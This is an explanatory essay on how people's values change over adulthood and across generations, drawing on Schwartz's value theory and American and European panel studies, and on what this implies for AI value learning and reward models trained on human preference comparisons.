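# How Human Values Change, and What AI Value Learning Needs to Know About It

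## What a value is and what it means for one to change

Researchers in value learning, a field of artificial intelligence (AI), try to infer what an AI system should aim for by looking at what people do, choose or say, because nobody knows how to write the aim down directly. They rely on judgments people made at a particular time, but people use the system later, often for years. If their values have changed in the meantime, a system that fits the old judgments perfectly may serve them badly.

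How serious that is depends on how much values change, in one person over a life and in a society over generations. Psychologists and sociologists have studied both for decades, mostly without AI in mind. They disagree, partly because "change" covers several things that are easy to mix up in a survey.

### Values, attitudes and preferences

A value is a broad goal or ideal that a person treats as important across many situations. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, and a preference is a ranking of options, which people show by choosing or by answering questions. Suppose Marta values security highly at home, at work and in politics. She likes her town's plan to put cameras on the main street, which is an attitude, and when the council asks residents how to spend next year's money, she states a preference by ranking the cameras above a new library.

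Now suppose Marta reads that burglars got hold of the footage in a neighbouring town. She turns against the cameras and puts the library first. Her attitude and her preference have both reversed because she values security, and that value has not changed. Conversely, she might come to care much less about security and still back the cameras because her sister installs them.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed one of the most prominent theories of values. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003) sets out a design for the European Social Survey, which repeats the same questions across Europe in successive rounds. It lists six features of values: they are beliefs tied to feeling, they refer to desirable goals, they hold across situations, they serve as standards for judging actions and people, they are ordered by importance, and that order guides action.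 The last feature matters most for what follows, because nearly any act serves some values and works against others. For example, going to church may express tradition and conformity but mean giving up some pleasure and excitement.

Schwartz complains that survey researchers mostly accept this picture but ask about attitudes anyway. He thinks it is risky to infer a value from an opinion, since several values can underlie the same opinion. Someone who picks free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Much of the evidence on how people change is about attitudes of this kind, and using it to draw conclusions about values requires a further argument about what underlies the answers.

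### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz derived ten values from three requirements he considers universal: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last row is next to the first.

| Value | Its central goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | status, control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
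| Achievement | success by social standards | self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | openness to change |
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people close to oneself | self-transcendence |
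| Tradition | respect for inherited customs and ideas | conservation |
| Conformity | restraint of what might upset others or break norms | conservation |
| Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and self | conservation |

The closer two values are on the circle, the easier they are to pursue together. Seeking success tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement is far from benevolence. Seeking success is compatible with seeking status, so achievement is next to power. The four groups form two axes, with self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence and openness to change opposite conservation. ("Conservation" here means keeping things as they are; concern for nature belongs to universalism.) Anything related to one value should therefore be related to the others in a pattern that follows their order around the circle. Religiosity, for example, is most strongly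 associated with tradition, and the association weakens in both directions until it reaches hedonism.

Schwartz reports that analyses of 210 samples from 67 countries support this structure. Most of the samples consisted of schoolteachers or undergraduates, and only 16 represented a nation or region, but the range of countries is still impressive. The circle itself is better supported than the division into ten separate values. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many values as they find useful; a refined version has 19. With Schwartz's original questionnaire, all ten values were distinct in only 30% of the samples he checked. In 76%, at least eight were distinct, with two neighbouring values blurred together.

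People differ a good deal in which values they put first, but *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that the average order of values is similar in most societal groups, based on findings from 82 countries.

### How the questionnaires work

The oldest instrument still in use for measuring values comes from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Respondents rank two lists of 18 abstract values each, from most to least important. Schwartz objects that the lists omit tradition and power, and that less educated respondents find the values too abstract.

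In his Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), people rate 57 terms, such as "social justice", as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance), and respondents first pick their most and least important values as anchors. His Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, without mentioning values. Respondents tick one of six boxes to show how much each person is like them. The full version has 40 portraits, and the European Social Survey used a 21-portrait version until its eleventh round.

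These instruments are not interchangeable. When Schwartz gave both the SVS and the PVQ to Israeli students, their scores on the two correlated at only 0.44 for conformity and 0.67 for security. Studies can also use the same label for different items. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) uses a Dutch survey in which people rated Rokeach's items instead of ranking them, and sorts the items into seven of Schwartz's values. Its "universalism" includes freedom, which Schwartz places under self-direction, and its "stimulation" includes a world of beauty, which he places under universalism. When two studies disagree about whether universalism rises with age, the first thing to check is whether they measured the same thing.

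The scores are also noisy. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite earlier work in which people's answers six weeks apart correlated at 0.75 on average. Few people overhaul their values in six weeks, so the correlation is probably below 1 mostly because of fluctuation, meaning changes in answers that don't persist, including measurement error.

Before comparing people, researchers often centre the ratings by subtracting each person's average from each of that person's scores. Suppose one respondent rates benevolence 6, security 5 and power 4, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2. Their averages are 5 and 3, so after centring both have scores of +1, 0 and −1. They have the same priorities but use the scale differently. Schwartz recommends a correction of this kind because trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so researchers need to know each value's relative importance.

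One argument against centring is that it discards information about how highly a person rates values overall. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that a person who rates everything low may simply not live by values very much, and that this could matter, for example for a sense of meaning in life. Centring can also make unchanged values appear to decline, which is easy to miss. Suppose a person rates all ten values at 4, and universalism then rises to 6 while the other ratings stay the same. The average is now 4.2, so the centred score for universalism goes up by 1.8 and each of the other nine goes down by 0.2, even though the person cares about those nine as much as before. It seems safest to report both centred and uncentred scores, as Smallenbroek and Stanciu do.

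### What can hold still while something else moves

Researchers can use value scores to test whether people keep their positions relative to one another (rank-order stability), whether the group's average rises or falls (mean-level change), and whether each person keeps the same order of priorities (ipsative stability). *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, explains rank-order stability as whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and ipsative stability as whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence.

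Three invented people show how far these can come apart.

| | Tradition, 2010 | Tradition, 2020 | Benevolence, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Ana is still the most traditional and Chloe the least, so rank-order stability is perfect. But the rank-order correlation doesn't reflect the one-point drop in the average or the change in each person's priorities. All three put tradition above benevolence in 2010 and below it in 2020.

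If the 2020 column were 3, 4 and 5 instead, the average would stay at 4, but Ana and Chloe would swap places. Because an unchanged average can hide people moving in opposite directions, personality researchers also look at how much individuals differ in their own changes. This is one of the four types of change that *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* distinguishes.

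Real data show the same separation. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people in their twenties and found rank-order correlations of 0.69 and then 0.77 over four-year gaps, while average scores changed. A claim that "values are stable" is therefore incomplete without the statistic behind it. For an AI system that has to weigh how much a person values tradition against how much they value benevolence, the order of that person's priorities is the most directly relevant measure.

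Two measurements are also not enough to tell a lasting change from a fluctuation. If Ana's tradition score drops from 5 to 4, researchers need at least a third survey to see whether it stays there.

### Age, period and cohort

Suppose a survey in 2020 includes a 60-year-old who scores 4.5 on conservation and a 30-year-old who scores 3.6. Perhaps people become more attached to order as they age, by 0.03 points a year, and the younger person will reach 4.5 in 2050. Or perhaps people keep the values of their youth for life, and those born in 1960 grew up in a more conservative time than those born in 1990. Both explanations fit the 0.9-point gap exactly. According to *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), many psychologists attribute such age differences to ageing, while political scientists attribute the same differences to cohorts, which are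 groups of people born around the same time.

More respondents would not help separate the effects of age and birth year. Age is the survey year minus the birth year, so within a single survey each determines the other.

The obvious remedy is a panel study, which asks the same people the same questions repeatedly over the years. Suppose the younger respondent scores 3.9 in 2030, at age 40. If the rise from her 2020 score is real, she has not simply kept the values of her youth. But the rise does not show that ageing changed her values, because something may have happened between 2020 and 2030 that raised scores among people of all ages, which researchers call a period effect.

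The difficulty is one of arithmetic. Write a person's score, apart from a constant, as

a × age + p × year + c × birth year.

Because age equals year minus birth year, adding any number v to the age effect a, subtracting it from the period effect p and adding it to the cohort effect c leaves every predicted score unchanged. If a = 0.03 and the other two are zero, people grow more conservative with age, and neither the year nor their birth year has an effect. Applying v = −0.03 gives a society in which age has no effect, everyone drifts towards conservation by 0.03 a year, and each later birth year starts 0.03 lower. These two very different explanations predict identical data for every age in every year. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, concludes from examples like this that no mechanical method can solve the problem, and that methods that seem to solve it contain hidden assumptions.

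Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, stress that only the straight-line trends are impossible to separate. Researchers can still detect a sudden jump in one year or a bend in the curve at a certain age. Fosse and Winship add that the data determine certain combinations of the trends. A single survey gives a − c, and following one cohort gives a + p. In the example, both equal 0.03. A researcher who is willing to assume that the period trend, p, lies between −0.01 and +0.01 a year can then conclude that the ageing trend, a, lies between 0.02 and 0.04. The assumption has to come from outside the data, but it can be modest, and readers can see and dispute it.

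Smallenbroek and Stanciu used figures on economic growth and unemployment to account for the financial crisis in their Dutch panel. They also stopped at 2019 because they saw no way to separate the effects of COVID-19 from those of ageing and cohort. Economic controls work only to the extent that the events of a period affect values through the economy.

### When the question changes and the person does not

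Everything so far assumes that a question keeps measuring the same thing over time. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a short set of questions in which people choose the most important goals for their country. Choosing "fighting rising prices" counts towards materialism, a concern with economic and physical security. More people choose it when inflation is high, so a researcher who compared a year of high inflation with a year of low inflation could report a fall in materialism when only inflation had changed. Schwartz cites a test of this by Clarke and colleagues (1999), who replaced the item with "creating more jobs". This substantially changed how many people counted as materialists, and when unemployment was high, the jobs version produced more of them.

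A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way at different times or in different groups. Researchers test for this by modelling each answer as an intercept, plus a loading times the underlying value, plus error. The loading is how strongly the answer follows the value. The intercept is how high people answer at a given level of the value, and inflation raises it for the question about prices. Researchers can compare how a value relates to other things across years if the loadings match, but to compare averages they need the intercepts to match too. Smallenbroek and Stanciu confirmed that both match in their Dutch data, but only for scales with at least three items, so they did not confirm it for stimulation, hedonism and self-direction.

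Sometimes the survey itself has to change. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a new 20-item scale that the European Social Survey introduced with its twelfth round, in 2025–26. Its scores are not directly comparable with those from the earlier scale. The team expects the relative importance of values to look much the same, but says it cannot confirm this until the data are in.

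Their interviews with 21 test respondents revealed a more basic ambiguity. Several Ukrainian refugees said the war had changed them and asked whether to answer as their pre-war or current selves. The team added the word "now" to the instructions.

### How value learning works, and where it assumes a fixed target

In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Engineers collect many of these comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. They usually assume that the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The engineers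 then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Some variants skip the separate reward model, and others let another AI system do some of the comparing.

The reward model is trained on preferences, which Marta's case shows are not the same as values. Its score also depends on the request and the answer but not on the date. Suppose every rater preferred A in one year and B two years later, and the engineers pool equal numbers of comparisons from both years. The best-fitting scores for A and B are then equal, so the reward model represents the public as indifferent between them, which was true in neither year. Fresh comparisons would fix this error, but only after someone had collected them and retrained the system, and someone would still have to decide whether the newer judgments should replace the older ones.

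More ambitious proposals make the same assumption openly. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines its subject as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour. This function is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome and captures what humans care about, and an AI system then maximises it. For the sake of argument, the essay assumes unlimited data, including observations of a person in any simulated environment with any set of false memories. A commenter objected that this does not help, because different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values. The essay's author replied that one could start from the person as they are now, with present memories intact. But the author conceded that anyone who accepts the objection in full has good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed, along with any other scheme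 in which an AI system maximises one. Some researchers have since built formal models in which the person's reward function can change.

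## The view that values settle early and societies change by generations

Whether a value learner needs to model changes in a person's values depends on how much adults' values change. One long-standing view in sociology is that people form their outlook while growing up and mostly keep it. On this view, news and conversation shift the views people report for a while, but those views later drift back. Societies still change, because old people die and younger people who grew up in different conditions take their place.

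*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) traces the idea to the sociologists Karl Mannheim, who wrote on the problem of generations, and Norman Ryder, who argued in 1965 for studying social change through cohorts. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin studied a version called the impressionable years hypothesis, in which attitudes change easily in early adulthood and then harden quickly. In a milder version, change only becomes less likely with age. Inglehart's theory of how prosperity changes societies also relies on the idea of formative years.

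People often contradict what they told a survey two years earlier, yet public opinion on many subjects moves steadily in one direction for decades. The view is plausible because it explains both facts. It holds that individual changes are mostly temporary and that the steady movement comes from generations replacing each other.

### How values form

Seven-year-olds struggle to answer a questionnaire about guiding principles, so researchers use pictures. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* describes the standard task. A child gets 20 stickers, two for each of Schwartz's ten values, on which a cartoon character does something that expresses the value. The child then ranks them from "very important" to "not at all important", and so cannot call everything important. In *The Motivational Aspect of Children's Delayed Gratification*, researchers gave the task to 205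 seven-year-olds from an Israeli twin study and asked them how they would like to be in their future life. That wording may measure what children admire more than what motivates them now.

*Values and value-related responses in early adolescence*, a study of Maltese students, summarises two larger projects. In one, 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries could tell Schwartz's value orientations apart, and generally put self-transcendence highest and self-enhancement lowest. In the other, the values of 4,615 children aged 6 to 12 came closer to Schwartz's circular model during middle childhood. So children have ordered values well before adolescence, though they may still reorder them by age thirty.

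The evidence on adolescence is thinner, though this view expects much of the change to happen then. *Value incoherence precedes value change* draws on studies of children and adolescents across cultures, and argues that young people's values become incoherent before they change. If so, this would help explain why values settle, since coherent values would be less likely to change. But Kiley and Vaisey call panel studies of adolescents' political socialisation rare, and their own data start at age 18. Vecchione and Schwartz found that rank-order correlations rose among people in their twenties, which fits the idea that values harden, but their study is small and starts after adolescence.

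Some of a person's baseline may not come from experience. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.33, heritability in the simplest calculation is twice the difference, or 0.34. Another 0.16 is associated with what twins share by growing up together, and the remaining 0.50 with whatever else makes twins differ, including measurement error.

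*The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of young adults, found an average heritability of 34 percent across a wide range of traits and outcomes, with estimates from 12 to 60 percent. Most of these are not values. Concern for the environment, at 53 percent, comes closest, since Schwartz counts care for nature as part of universalism. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, used a score that adds up many small genetic differences associated with neuroticism. The score's association with values rose and fell in a wave around Schwartz's circle. This supports the circle and some genetic influence on values, but it does not estimate how heritable any value is.

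Heritability also gives a rough estimate of how closely children should resemble their parents. A parent passes on half of their genes, so in the simplest model genes alone produce a parent-child correlation of half the heritability. That would be 0.17 for the average trait in the twin study and about 0.27 for environmental concern. A closer resemblance would have to come from upbringing, shared circumstances or parents who resemble each other. Similarity between parents also complicates the twin calculation, because it makes fraternal twins more similar genetically. *Missing compared to what?* reviews work on social attitudes by Martin and colleagues, who added data on spouses to their twin data. It also reports that an earlier analysis of personality found no sign that the shared home had an effect. If this held for values too, the formative influences would lie mostly outside the family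 or would affect children in the same family differently.

Inherited differences fit a stable baseline, but they cannot explain why one generation differs from the next, since a population's genes hardly change in thirty years. On this view, differences between generations must come from formative experiences that people of about the same age share.

### Two models of a survey answer

Most theories of social change assume something about what happens when one person answers the same question year after year. Kiley and Vaisey write the two main possibilities as equations. The settled dispositions model is

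answer now = fixed baseline + passing influence.

The active updating model is

answer now = last answer + new influence.

Neither equation limits how large the influences are. Someone with a settled disposition may give very different answers from one survey to the next, perhaps because the question confuses them or because of that morning's news. In the settled-disposition model, these influences average out to zero for each person over time. In the updating model, each influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer. Updating doesn't require careful thought or better information, since a person who picks up an opinion from new friends and keeps it is updating too.

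Suppose a respondent answers 2 on a five-point scale in 2006 and 4 in 2008. If she has updated her view, 4 is her new starting point, so the best guess for 2010 is 4 and the 2006 answer adds nothing. If she has a settled baseline, both answers are equally good evidence of it, and the best guess is about 3.

Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one formula:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

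The weight φ (phi) is 0.5 if the first two answers are equally informative, as in the settled model, and approaches 1 if only the latest one matters. The factor β (beta) measures how well the first two answers predict the third. If people answered at random, β would be 0, and the best guess for everyone would be the sample average. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 isolates the effect of φ. The respondent who answered 2 and then 4 then has a predicted third answer of 3 when φ is 0.5, and of 3.2 when φ is 0.6.

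### What the American panels show

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of adults in the United States, included three panels between 2006 and 2014. The members of each panel were interviewed three times, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey pooled the panels and tested 183 items, including opinions on abortion and government spending and behaviour such as going to church. For each item they compared a model that estimated φ from the data with one that fixed it at 0.5, using a measure of fit that penalises the extra free parameter.

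The results only partly support the summary "values are settled." The fixed version was better for 75 items, about 40 percent, which showed no sign of lasting change. The free version was better for the other 108, so most items showed at least some updating. But φ was usually between 0.5 and 0.6, much closer to the settled model than to full updating.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Its φ of 0.62 was higher than that of three quarters of the items. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were all noise, about half of the 257, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

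That subtraction probably undercounts, because some of the 129 would have really changed too. Suppose x people changed for good and the rest of the 257 split evenly. Then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, which gives x = 37, or 1.6 percent of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey themselves find lasting change in less than 1 percent of the sample for most items and in no more than 5 percent for any. Even doubled, those figures would be small for a two-year period, but they could add up. If a different 1.6 percent changed for good every two years, about 16 percent would have after twenty years.

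In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) tested the same items with a method that has to fit all three answers, not just predict the last. Correlations illustrate the idea. In *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, Hout (2022) reports that people's positions on a scale from liberal to conservative correlated at 0.62 with their own positions two years earlier. If each person's answers fluctuated independently around a fixed baseline, answers four years apart should also correlate at 0.62. If each answer depended only on the one before, the correlation should fall to about 0.62 × 0.62, or 0.38.

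The later paper's abstract refers to more than 500 questions, but these are the same 183 items, analysed separately in each panel, giving 536 data sets.

| | Kiley and Vaisey | Vaisey and Kiley |
|---|---|---|
| What they tested | 183 items, panels pooled | 536 combinations of item and panel |
| No lasting change preferred | 41% | 71% |
| Some lasting change preferred | 59% | 16% |
| Inconclusive | not a category | 13% |

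Among the items that all three panels included, 69 favoured the settled model every time. Only three favoured updating every time: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun item is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it, so a change in the answer should last.

The jump from 41 to 71 percent is less impressive than it looks because, as Vaisey and Kiley explain, pooling favours updating if even one panel contains it. They also concede that a single panel may include too few changers to detect, since 1 percent of a 1,200-person panel is 12 people. The settled model is therefore preferred partly because it is simpler and the data are too sparse to reject it. Both studies support the claim that lasting change is uncommon over two to four years, but they cannot establish exactly how uncommon, because measurement error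 has the same effect as a passing influence and pushes φ towards 0.5.

The test also misses lasting changes that everyone shares. Suppose everyone's support for a policy rises by one point and stays there. People keep their positions relative to one another, so the first two answers remain equally good predictors of who will score high in the third. The formula puts the whole rise into the constant α, and φ stays at 0.5 even though every respondent has changed permanently. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this limitation. The later paper partly addresses it, because a model that also assumes no change in the average fitted 83 percent of the 536 data sets acceptably. But such a test could easily miss a slow drift over only four years.

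The evidence on age is mixed. If people's views settle in early adulthood, most updating should happen among the young. Kiley and Vaisey found consistent age differences for only 22 of the 108 survey items that showed any updating, and on eight of those 22, older people updated more. One of the eight is about whether ageing parents should live with their children, which people may not think about seriously until their own parents are old. The best evidence for the impressionable years comes from social trust and whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, where all signs of updating disappeared after age 30. Defenders of the view can reply that many other opinions had settled before 18, which the survey cannot test.

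### Cohort replacement

Population averages can move a long way even if adults rarely change permanently. Suppose, for illustration, that each year 1.5 percent of the original adults die and are replaced by the same number of young people, who score half a standard deviation higher on some value. After 20 years, newcomers make up 30 percent of adults, and the average has moved by 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations, although nobody has changed their mind. The full half standard deviation would take about 67 years. The average in a series of ordinary polls would move by the same amount if every adult had changed by 0.15 standard deviations, so researchers have to follow individuals or compare cohorts to tell whether people changed or were replaced.

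In 1972, over 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, attributes about 85 percent of this change to cohort replacement. Vaisey and Omar Lizardo had already compared period and cohort effects across a range of opinions in *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?* (2016), and Kiley and Vaisey report that the comparison pointed to cohort replacement as the more likely source of broad cultural change. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, reached a similar conclusion from 178 items and added that ageing seldom seemed to influence attitudes.

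Any division of change into age, period and cohort effects depends on an outside assumption, because any two of the three determine the third. In the model Vaisey presents, the assumption is that period and cohort effects each scatter around zero, which helps determine whether a steady trend is attributed to period or to cohort.

Hout compares differences between cohorts with change within them, for 283 variables from 1972 to 2018. This avoids part of the difficulty because he doesn't have to separate ageing from period. The differences between cohorts were larger for 195 of them (69 percent). Attitudes to premarital sex fit the theory almost perfectly. In the early 1970s, 62 percent of Americans born before 1915 thought it always wrong, while 51 percent of those born in 1954 thought it not wrong at all, and neither group changed much afterwards.

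Still, 69 percent probably overstates the support for this view a little. Hout grouped birth years so that cohorts and survey years had equal numbers of categories, but the cohorts span more than a century of births and the surveys only 46 years. If opinion moved by the same amount per birth year and per survey year, the cohorts would differ more simply because they cover more time.

Evidence from fiction also supports this view. In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) analysed 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. For 54.7 percent of the variance explained by time, an author's year of birth was a better explanation than a book's year of publication. Authors' writing did change over their careers, but the pace of change fell steeply with age.

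Errors in publication dates would make the year of publication look less important than it is. Underwood and colleagues started from a collection that dated some books by the earliest surviving library copy, and they checked it against dates that other researchers had assigned by hand to reduce such errors. I would not put much weight on whether the result is above or below 50 percent. The steep slowdown with age is more informative, because novelists have strong professional reasons to keep up with fashion. But a writing style is not a value, and much of the literary change was still associated with the year of publication.

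### Where the view fits badly

Gay marriage is the clearest exception. During the panel years, many leading Democrats, including President Obama, came out in favour of it, and so did some Republicans. In their first analysis, Kiley and Vaisey found updating on all six of the survey's questions about gay rights. Hout finds that, over the longer run, opinion on gay marriage changed as much within cohorts as between them. Kiley and Vaisey think the subject was prominent enough to make many people reconsider. They add that public attention is limited, so opinion can change this way on only a few subjects at once.

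Marijuana seems to me a bigger problem for the view. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on legalisation and concluded that cohort replacement was the main cause of the change in opinion. But in Hout's data, support rose from 17 percent in 1987 to 67 percent in 2018, and people born after the 1950s differ little in any given year from those born in 1954. He finds about as much change within cohorts as between them, as he does for gay marriage. The test probably missed the change within cohorts because support rose by similar amounts among most people, which kept their relative positions the same and φ low. Gay marriage may have looked different in the panels because some people changed their minds and others didn't. If so, low updating on an item is weak evidence that cohort replacement caused its trend.

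Party identity is another kind of exception. It is more stable than political outlook (Hout gives a two-year correlation of 0.81 for party and 0.62 for the liberal-conservative scale). Yet when people switch parties, the change tends to last, while a change in how liberal they call themselves tends to reverse. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that a change is more likely to last when it has outside support, which a private opinion lacks. Switching parties can mean changing a public registration, and someone who starts going to church makes friends there who expect to see them again.

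The items also mostly measure attitudes and behaviour, not values in Schwartz's sense. A broad value might well be steadier than an opinion about a particular policy, which would support the view even more strongly. But one item, on whether children should obey or think for themselves, comes close to a choice between conformity and self-direction. It is one of a handful of items showing updating that Kiley and Vaisey could not easily explain. Perhaps having children changes people's minds about this.

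### What a value learner could assume if the view is right

For an adult over 30, a system should therefore average a person's past answers instead of trusting the latest one. If a user prefers cautious advice in three sessions and bold advice in the fourth, the fourth is probably a fluctuation. Repeated measurement is worthwhile because averaging four answers halves the typical error if the fluctuations are independent. Old answers also remain useful. Kiley and Vaisey note that for most items, an answer from four years ago predicts a person's current view about as well as one from two years ago.

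A model of a whole population's values would go out of date even if every model of an individual stayed accurate. In the illustration above, 30 percent of adults are new after 20 years, and data from the start include none of their views. Engineers would need to sample each new generation as it came of age and give less weight to data from people who had died, but they would have less need to question everyone else again.

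The weight a system gives to recent answers should vary by topic. φ can guide this choice, since it measures how much more the latest answer should count than the one before. A system could weight answers equally for most opinions and favor recent ones on party identity, on habits that other people help to sustain and on any issue where public opinion is shifting. It should also favor recent answers from people in their twenties, at least on subjects such as social trust. When the object of a question has changed, the old answer may be nearly useless. Confidence in the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the panel that spanned the change from Bush to Obama, because people were now judging a different government.

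How far a system can rely on any of this also depends on why people's views settle. Vaisey lists whether the cause is developmental or institutional as an open question. If people become less changeable simply because they get older, a system could count on an adult's baseline almost anywhere. But if jobs, marriages and friendships keep opinions stable, the baseline may last only as long as they do, and the system would need to notice when a user gets divorced or moves to another country.

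## The view that values go on changing through adult life

Adults' values may look settled by middle age simply because their lives have become more predictable. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) recounts this argument, which the sociologist Norval Glenn made in 1980. Many people start their first proper job, move in with a partner and have a child within a few years in their twenties, but can go several years in their fifties without a comparable change. If values follow the roles people take on, older people may be just as open to change as younger people but meet fewer influences that could change them.

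This view fits most of the evidence for settled values, but it makes a different prediction about a 55-year-old who emigrates or loses her husband. If values follow roles, her survey answers should stay changed for as long as her new life lasts, rather than drift back to a fixed baseline once the upheaval is over.

Adults' values may also change for reasons other than their roles. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) summarises Schwartz's list of what can change an adult's values: events that affect a whole society, such as wars and pandemics; physical decline; and life events such as marrying or retiring. Because physical decline mostly comes late in life, change could speed up again in old age, while a war could change people's values at any age.

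### How a new role could change a value

The psychologists Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin distinguish an automatic route to value change from an effortful one. On the automatic route, a person's surroundings keep bringing a value to mind until it matters more to them, without their deciding anything. A new nurse who spends every shift attending to other people's needs might come to value benevolence more. On the effortful route, people think about what they value and revise it. A manager whose colleague collapses from overwork might ask himself what his next promotion is for, and decide that achievement matters less than he thought. An AI system could learn about the manager's change by asking him, but the nurse might not think to mention hers.

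Smallenbroek and Stanciu interpret their Dutch data with the neo-socioanalytic model, which treats values as one layer of personality. They consider four of its eight principles well documented. According to the social investment principle, a man who becomes a father at 30 changes because he commits himself to the role, so a father who leaves the childcare to others should change less. The maturity principle is that people become more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, which helps them function in society. Under the plasticity principle, the father's surroundings could still change him at 60. The cumulative continuity principle is that rank-order stability increases up to about age 60 and then levels off or falls.

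The model is plausible but hard to refute. Smallenbroek and Stanciu expected adults to become more socially oriented with age. Younger adults did, which the researchers count as evidence for maturity. But older adults gave benevolence and conformity less relative importance over time, which the researchers suggest could be evidence for plasticity. A theory that can accommodate both results predicts little about the direction of change. The timing of change is a better test. If roles cause the change, values should shift after people take on a role and not before.

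### A straight line for each person

To the settled dispositions and active updating models that Kiley and Vaisey compared, the sociologist Philipp Lersch added another in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023). In his life course adaption model,

answer now = personal starting level + personal yearly change × years + passing influence.

The starting level covers everything that shaped the person before the first interview, including upbringing. Someone whose yearly change is zero has a settled disposition. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the model also allows for delayed effects. For example, childhood events might influence someone's views on family only once they start a family of their own. In the updating model, earlier experiences can affect a person's current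 answer only through their previous one.

The models predict different answers from the same person. Suppose a woman answers 2, 3 and 4 on some question in 2000, 2010 and 2020. If she has a settled baseline, the best guess for 2030 is her average, 3. If she updates, it is her latest answer, 4. If her answers follow a straight line, it is 5. In that last case, a value learner that averaged her answers would be two points too low, and adding more old answers would not help. But three noisy answers are a poor basis for a trend line, and a system that extended every apparent trend would often be wrong too.

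Lersch tested the model on 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six panel studies in five countries. The panels ran for 3 to 36 years, with 3 to 18 interviews. Edelmann and colleagues report that 297 measures (69 percent) supported lasting individual change and 112 (26 percent) supported a settled baseline. The other 19 were inconclusive, and none supported the updating model.

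The tally can make the changes seem larger than they are. On average, people changed by about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Someone exactly in the middle of the population who kept moving in one direction at that pace for forty years would end up at about the 61st percentile. Kiley and Vaisey had also found some lasting change on most items, but not much on any of them, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a small change.

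The same average could also result if one person in ten moved by 0.7 standard deviations and nobody else moved. A system that assumed slow drift for everyone would then be slightly wrong about most people and very wrong about a few. Lersch found that change varies more from person to person in younger cohorts, so the average may be least useful for them.

A straight line can also miss change altogether. If a person's interest in novelty falls for ten years and then recovers over the next ten, the best-fitting line is flat, and the model treats the fall and recovery as fluctuation.

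### What the panels on values found

Lersch's items cover attitudes as well as values, so panels that ask the same people about values are more direct evidence. Besides the German and Dutch studies, *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed a national sample in New Zealand for three years. The table shows how the average scores of the people in each panel changed over time. The New Zealand results are taken from Smallenbroek and Stanciu's account, which other researchers' descriptions contradict.

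| Study | People and period | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, peace activists | 242 Germans, 1999–2017 | self-transcendence, conservation | self-enhancement; openness fell, then recovered |
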